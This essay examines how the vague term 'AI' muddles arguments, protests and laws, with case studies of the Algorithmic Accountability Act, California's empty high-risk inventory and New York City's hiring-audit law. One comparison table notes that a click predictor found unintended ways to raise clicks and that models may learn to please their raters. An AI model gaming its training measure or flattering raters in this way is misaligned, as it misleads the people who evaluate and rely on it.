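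Protesters are often even vaguer. Luccioni and LaCroix describe placards at anti-AI protests that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use, and graffiti reading "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. They think the protesters treat AI as a single powerful agent, and so repeat the companies' own story about it. This criticism is a little harsh, since people in the same crowd can have different complaints and nobody expects protesters to define their terms on a placard.

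Some of the complaints don't depend on the meaning of "AI". San Francisco, New York State and Thailand are among the places that have temporarily halted the construction of data centres. If the reason is the strain on electricity and water, a halt targets the source of the problem, because a data centre uses power whatever kind of model it runs. If the reason is the danger of frontier models, the halt is too broad because it also stops a data centre meant for weather forecasting, and it still leaves developers free to train their models elsewhere.

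### Predictive and generative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor propose separating predictive AI from generative AI. Collins (2026) explains in *Narayanan and Kapoor’s AI Snake Oil* that predictive AI forecasts outcomes, particularly what people will do, so that someone can make a decision. Examples are predicting whether a customer will buy something or whether a defendant will break the conditions of bail.

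They are much more positive about generative AI than about predictive AI, which, in Collins's summary, they think isn't any good. This is almost the reverse of the common impression that chatbots are unreliable and predictive scores are objective. Judging the two separately also means that several of the arguments above no longer work, because a failure in one category doesn't automatically count against the other.

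Collins finds the distinction useful but would divide predictive AI further, because an automated decision rule is very different from a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Of the four test systems, the credit score is predictive and the chatbot is generative, but the other two fit neither category well. The face matcher identifies someone who is already in front of the camera, and the chess engine chooses a move.

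The two categories can also overlap, because one describes what people use a system for and the other describes what it produces. A landlord could use a language model, which is generative, to predict how likely each applicant is to pay the rent. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about predicting people would apply in full to this use. Whether a tenant pays next year may depend on an illness or a lost job that hasn't happened yet, and neither a frontier model nor a logistic regression can find that in an application form.

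### When evidence carries over

The landlord's case shows that evidence about a simple system is sometimes good evidence about a frontier model. An inference from system A to system B is reasonable when three things hold:

- some feature of A, or of the way people use it, caused the result
- B has the same feature, or people use B in the same way
- B has no other difference that would prevent the result

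Learning from human records is often a relevant similarity between a narrow classifier and a frontier model, but the shared name "AI" never is. If a lender trains a credit score on past decisions that were biased against some group, the formula can reproduce the bias, and a language model can similarly pick up prejudices from what people have written. But a developer may have trained the language model further to correct this, so evidence of bias in credit scores is a good reason to test the model for bias, not a substitute for the test.

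| Evidence about a simpler system | Shared feature | What it supports about frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A click predictor found ways to raise clicks that its makers didn't want | Training on an imperfect measure | Models may learn to please their raters |
| Police officers trusted a false face match | People's trust in a machine's output | Officials may trust a wrong answer from a chatbot |
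| Chess engines caused no catastrophe | None that matters, since they can only choose moves | Very little |
| AlphaFold predicted protein structures | Some of the underlying methods | Progress in general methods can help science |

Defenders of frontier models can find a sounder argument in the last row than the one about climate. AlphaFold and language models both rely on attention, a technique for deciding which parts of the input matter to each other. Researchers first made attention prominent in translating text, so work on language did help biology. The defenders still need evidence that today's spending will have similar benefits. Ghosh and colleagues fear the opposite, arguing that developers are converging on chatbots while specialised tools decline.

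Shared hardware also justifies some general claims. Frontier models and face matchers can run on the same kinds of chip, so a shortage or an export ban can affect both. But training a face matcher takes only a tiny fraction of the computation that a frontier model needs. The need for more image classifiers in hospitals is therefore not much of a reason to build a vast data centre.

The strongest objection to separating narrow systems from frontier models is that the boundary keeps moving. Luccioni and LaCroix note that both a language model and a small program using XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many simple decision trees, can help detect breast cancer. A patient who hears that "AI" read her scan can't tell which one was used. If it was the language model, reports of chatbots making things up are relevant to her. Dahlgren makes a related point about Claude, which is both a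 language model and a reinforcement learning agent, meaning it has also learned by trial and reward.

As general models take over specialised work, some of the failed arguments will start to succeed. Luccioni and LaCroix found that language models have done little for the climate so far, but a single important discovery would change that. If an employer uses a frontier model to score job applicants, any harm the scores cause will be direct evidence about frontier models. So the substitution has to name the system people are actually using at the time.

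### Whether the confusion is deliberate

Two papers from 2026 argue that the ambiguity is useful to the companies that sell AI. Polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings, is usually innocent. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call it strategic when a speaker means to convey different senses to different audiences, or to convey one sense while remaining able to deny it.

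They coin the word "glosslighting" for a version of this that they find throughout the field. A researcher or company gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, benefits from the familiar meaning, and can fall back on the technical one if challenged. One of their examples is "agent", which in ordinary speech means something that has intentions and can be responsible for what it does. In a product, an "agentic" system is often a loop in which a language model produces text, uses a tool, stores the result and repeats. A company can advertise an agent in the ordinary sense and, when a critic objects, say that it only meant the loop.

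LaCroix and colleagues focus mostly on words like "agent", "hallucination" and "alignment". In a November 2026 paper, Luccioni and LaCroix extend the argument to "AI" itself and distinguish three problems. The word doesn't refer consistently to one class of things, there is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the techniques people call AI may have no common nature. Huang's remark about the climate illustrates the first problem, and the European dispute over whether a chess engine is AI illustrates the second.

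Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that if "AI" doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern it will "necessarily" fail. This goes too far, because a law can define its own terms. California and Colorado have each regulated something fairly specific without settling what AI is. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves cite laws on particular applications as notable exceptions.

They are more persuasive about who benefits when the public thinks of AI as one thing. A company can then raise money on the promise of future systems and blame present failures on the technology's strangeness. They think this happened after the Hugging Face incident, when talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like unpredictable behaviour by its software.

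But a company can benefit from confusion that it didn't plan, and the evidence of intent in both papers is thin. Neither cites an internal memo, a marketing brief or an interview in which someone admits to choosing a word because it was vague. The best evidence in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* concerns a well-known research paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers state in the title that the method "elicits reasoning", although in the text they leave open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'". This shows that they knew the word had two senses, but not that they wanted to mislead anyone, since people shorten titles for many reasons.

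LaCroix and colleagues also cite research that found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, and suggested that companies might aim their marketing at these people. This shows that companies have an incentive to keep customers confused, but the suggestion came from researchers and isn't evidence that any company acted on it.

LaCroix and colleagues answer that "strategic" doesn't require a conscious intention to deceive, and that foreseeable effects and institutional incentives are enough. This makes their thesis much easier to defend, but it departs from their first definition, in which the speaker intends the different senses. Most readers will take "strategic" to mean deliberate, so the word has a striking everyday sense and a weaker technical one that they can fall back on, which is uncomfortably close to what they call glosslighting. They explain their usage openly,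 but they also insist that footnotes and disclaimers don't excuse a misleading term.

Ordinary vagueness explains a good deal. Researchers were using "hallucination" in the 1980s, long before companies sold chatbots. In text processing it meant a completely mistaken analysis, while in image processing it came to mean invented detail that could be useful. In the 1970s the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave their code names like "UNDERSTAND", and he thought such names were most likely to mislead the programmers themselves. Someone who is sincerely confused will write the same sentences as someone who is being strategic.

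One could look for evidence that distinguishes the two. A strategic speaker would use the broad sense when claiming benefits and switch to a narrow one when facing rules or blame. Huang's broad usage fits the first part of this pattern, but his interview with Klein doesn't show him making the switch. Amodei fits the pattern badly, because he specified frontier models in his dispute with the Pentagon when he could have used a vaguer word. Earlier drafts of an advertisement would be better evidence if they showed that a company had replaced "logistic regression" with "AI" because the new word misled customers.

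LaCroix and colleagues argue that once a misunderstanding is predictable and well documented, people who keep using the word are responsible for the result, whatever their intent. Similarly, under American law on deceptive advertising, a regulator can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company intended to mislead.

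## Proposals to drop the word or to write rules without it

The simplest remedy for a word that predictably misleads people is to stop using it, and one American policy institute has tried this with "AI". Some writers would keep the word but define it separately for each law. Others would write laws about decisions and harms so that nobody has to define AI.

### Georgetown stops saying "AI"

On 17 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". In *Artifice and Intelligence*, the center's director, Emily Tucker (2022), starts from Alan Turing's prediction that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Tucker believes this has come true because of marketing, not because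 machines think.

In her view, "AI" now works mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". People use the term instead of describing products clearly, which suits the companies that sell surveillance software and the governments that buy it. She concludes from 2021 research by the FrameWorks Institute that people don't know what AI is but assume it is smarter than they are.

Tucker gave the centre four guidelines. Staff should be as specific as possible about what a technology is and how it works, admit where corporate or government secrecy prevents them from knowing, name the companies responsible, and attribute actions to people rather than software. For example, they would write that states have hired the company ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching software, to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, rather than that states use AI to do this.

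Plain wording works very well for the credit score. A reader who learns that a lender adds up weighted facts about missed payments and borrowing knows most of what there is to know about the score. Plain wording also suits the face matcher and the chess engine. It helps less with a chatbot, because "software trained to predict text" applies to both a student's weekend project and a frontier model, and doesn't indicate what either can do. It is also longer, and someone searching for news about AI may never find text that uses it.

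Some people who share Tucker's worries have not fully adopted her remedy. In *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) object to people calling everything "AI" but still use "genAI" for generative systems.

### Whether plainer words change trust

Tucker assumes that the usual vocabulary makes people think too highly of the technology. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, cite her declaration and test part of that assumption. They invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two legal tools or two shopping assistants, and wrote two short pitches for each. One pitch described the software in human terms, such as knowing, choosing or telling people things, and the other avoided such terms. A personal assistant called Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version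 and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other.

The 954 participants saw a human-like pitch for one product in each pair and a plain pitch for the other. Some chose the product they would trust more for themselves, some chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and some made both choices in turn.

If the language made no difference, people should have chosen the human-like pitches about half the time. They did so in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust (51.0%) and 2,529 of 4,968 about better output (50.9%). Neither result differs significantly from half. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points if the choices are treated as independent, so any average effect is small.

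Results for some products differed from the averages. When asked about their own trust, people in both studies favoured the human-like pitches for personal assistants. They favoured the plain pitch for one legal tool, Judy, but the human-like pitch for its rival. With so many comparisons, a few significant results would turn up by chance.

The experiment counts against the idea that human-like language generally makes people trust a product more. It is weaker evidence about the word "AI" itself, because the pitches changed many words at once and three of the product names, including DermAI Scan, contained "AI". Participants also had to choose one product even if they distrusted both, as many said they did. Besides trust, Tucker is concerned with whether people know how a system works and who is responsible for it, which the experiment didn't measure.

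Some of the participants' comments suggest that companies could abuse plainer language, a risk she doesn't discuss. One person trusted Cameron with their data more than "any AI", apparently without realising that the pattern matching was AI. Another preferred a legal tool because it didn't use neural networks, but the plain pitch had only renamed them "weighted networks". These are only a few comments, but a firm whose customers dislike AI could sell them "automatic pattern matching" and ignore the rest of Tucker's guidelines.

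### Keeping the word and adding "not AGI"

In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recalls that he wrote "LLM" instead of "AI" for a year, but gave up after having to explain the term in every article. He accepts that "AI" makes people think of the all-knowing machines in films, and that this is harmful when people let software make important decisions. But he doesn't think refusing to use the word corrects the impression. He would instead tell people that ChatGPT is "not AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence).

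Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, he apologised for being rude to people who argue about whether AI is intelligent. The practical point about "LLM" still seems right, and the comments about Cameron support it, since a more accurate term doesn't help readers who don't recognise it.

The phrase "It's not AGI" is less useful. In January 2024 Willison thought nobody would dispute that ChatGPT wasn't AGI, but AGI has no agreed test and the models have improved a lot since. The phrase also clears up only the confusion between a chatbot and a film robot. Telling a rejected borrower that the credit score isn't AGI would be true but wouldn't help, because the borrower needs to know that it isn't a chatbot either.

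### Defining AI for one purpose

A law can't avoid definitions as easily as an essay can. In *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2022) explains that drafters have to choose whether to define AI by comparison with human intelligence or by technical capabilities, and whether to cover only complex modern systems or older, simpler methods too.

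Technical definitions of AI are more precise than definitions based on human intelligence, but they go out of date, while the human-based ones adapt to new technology. A company can escape a technical definition by using a method it omits. It can also escape a human-based one by arguing that the task never needed intelligence, which is an example of the AI effect.

O'Shaughnessy would start with a broad definition and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target a harm that only complex systems cause. His best example is the British exam scandal of 2020. After school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, regulators used an algorithm to work out grades from teachers' assessments and past results. Students and parents protested, and senior civil servants resigned, even though the algorithm relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A definition limited to deep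 learning would have excluded this algorithm, and would exclude the credit score for the same reason.

This approach can handle all four test systems if the drafters know what they are worried about. A law on biased lending needs a definition that includes logistic regression. A law on models that could help make weapons can cover only the chatbot's underlying model, as the American frontier laws do with their compute thresholds. The drawback is that "AI" then means something different in each law, and a lender may have to ask its lawyers about the same formula under several of them.

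In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, an Aspen Digital handbook, Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) trace most legal definitions of AI to four sources: the 2018 defence law, the OECD, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the European Union's term "general-purpose AI". They find that legislators with very different goals often copy the wording whole, with little idea of the assumptions behind it.

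O'Shaughnessy suggests that legislators write a broad definition and let regulators add precise ones. This approach became harder in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Garcia concludes that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies. This goes a little too far, since Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. But leaving the term vague no longer gives the agency that power.

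In his closing chapter, "When not to define AI", Garcia recommends first asking whether a law needs the term at all. Discrimination, unsafe products and deception existed before AI. Like Kaminski, he observes that other terms, such as "consequential decision", often determine what a law covers, and he adds that those terms would sometimes be enough on their own.

### Regulating the decision

The best-known substitute for "AI" is "automated decision system", from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill that Congress has never passed. The 2019 version covers any computational process that makes a decision, or helps people make one, and affects consumers. The 2022 version covers any system that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment".

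Critics object that the bill's wording covers spreadsheets. Cavello answers that a spreadsheet is a very consequential technology when people use it to make consequential decisions. The bill limits its reach in other ways, by applying only to larger companies and to "critical decisions" on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Its wording also needed no change after ChatGPT, whereas the OECD had to revise its definition of AI.

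The bill's language may age less well with AI agents, because leaving out the name of a technology doesn't remove every assumption about how people will use it. The bill doesn't define "decision", and an agent can carry out a long series of actions without anybody identifying one of them as a decision. Cavello thinks the language may need another look for this reason.

A 2023 New York bill, the "New York Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights", regulates "automated systems" despite its title. Its statement of intent, as quoted by MultiState, describes these as systems that make decisions "without human intervention". If a court took that literally, a lender could evade it by having a clerk sign off on every refusal. California's privacy regulator anticipated this in its 2025 rules, under which a human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, actually analyse it along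 with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Two laws in force use almost the same definition. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers hiring and promotion. Its definition, which *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes, has the same list of techniques as the 2025 moratorium bill and applies to tools that issue a "simplified output" to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. California's AB 302, of 2023, requires the state to list its agencies' high-risk systems. Its definition omits "substantially" and excludes spam filters, calculators and databases.

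| | Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2022 version | California's inventory law | New York City's hiring law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Covered when a large lender uses it | Covered if a state agency uses it to help decide about someone | Only if an employer uses it to screen people |
| Face recognition | Covered if a critical decision rests on the match | Covered if the match helps decide something significant about someone | Only if it helps decide whom to hire or promote |
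| Chess engine | Technically covered, but makes no critical decisions | No | No |
| Chatbot | Covered if a critical decision rests on its answer | Covered if it scores or recommends people, less clearly if it writes a long assessment | The same, but only for hiring and promotion |

In theory, the laws achieve a good result, much like that of Colorado's 2026 act, because they cover credit scores but not chess engines. However, they cannot regulate a chatbot that harms someone in conversation, since no one has made a decision about that person.

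### California's empty inventory

In California's first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (California Department of Technology, 2025), none of the 198 state agencies that responded reported a high-risk system. CalMatters (2026) published a commentary by people who requested the underlying records and received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency.

The answer was wrong. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) notes that the prison department had used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners, for at least a decade. The state's employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people around New Year 2021.

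The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use. They include an unemployment fraud detector, a tool that checks whether students used AI to write their assignments, and COMPAS. The department attributes the difference from the first inventory to closer questioning of the agencies. A change of wording can't explain it, because the legal definition was the same both times.

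One entry, the California Static Risk Assessment, shows the advantage of the substitute term. It uses age, gender and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release on parole. It resembles a credit score, and trained staff can calculate it by hand. Few people would think of it when asked about AI, but prisoners with the highest score can't join certain programmes that prepare them for release.

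Agencies still judge for themselves whether a system qualifies. Six of them reported systems and then withdrew them, with the department's agreement. Most of the reasons are sensible, since software that studies traffic or detects hackers doesn't make decisions about individuals. Others expose weaknesses in the definition. The Department of Rehabilitation said that its "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" only compiled data, a function the law excludes. The state's health care access department argued, among other things, that its funding portal used no machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. The substitute term therefore still depends on a list of techniques, and it may not cover a system that refuses people by hand-written rules.

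The department interviewed agencies that reported a system but does not describe interviewing any that said they had none. CalMatters objects that the law depends entirely on self-reporting. A better inventory would ask agencies to list all software that scores, ranks or flags people and let someone else decide which entries are high-risk.

According to KPBS, the inventory also omits the state's chatbots, including an assistant called Poppy and the state university's version of ChatGPT. Leaving them out is probably correct, because drafting a memo isn't a decision about anyone. But an employee could use Poppy to rank job applicants, and an inventory that classifies each product only once would not record that use.

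### New York City's disputes and missing audits

Replacing "AI" with another term can lead to the same dispute over what the term covers, as it did in New York City. In 2017 the city council created a task force on "automated decision systems". O'Shaughnessy recounts that one city agency said the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. After eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems the city should oversee.

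Local Law 144 has a settled definition, but it is hard to tell whether employers comply. Employers that use a covered tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found only 116 audits in total by early November 2024.

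Outsiders can't tell whether the rest have no such software, have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, or are breaking it. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. A company can say that a ranking is only one factor and so doesn't "substantially" assist the decision.

Weak enforcement makes this worse. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and faulted the law for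 not defining key aspects clearly. Clearer wording would help a little, but no definition can do much if the regulated company applies it and nobody checks.

### Banning the harm itself

A law can also avoid naming the tool. New York outlawed sexual deepfakes in 2023 without defining AI. Its legislators added "an image created or altered by digitization" to an existing law against publishing intimate images without consent. The law applies whether someone used an image generator or photo-editing software, so a defendant gains nothing by arguing about what counts as AI.

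A ban on discriminatory lending applies to credit scores whatever formula the lender uses. But a rejected applicant can't easily prove discrimination without knowing that a formula was involved or how it scored other applicants, which is why inventories and audits are worth having despite their poor record. Punishment afterwards would come too late for the catastrophes that California's and New York's frontier laws address. Those laws have to impose duties on developers in advance, so they must describe the models in some way.
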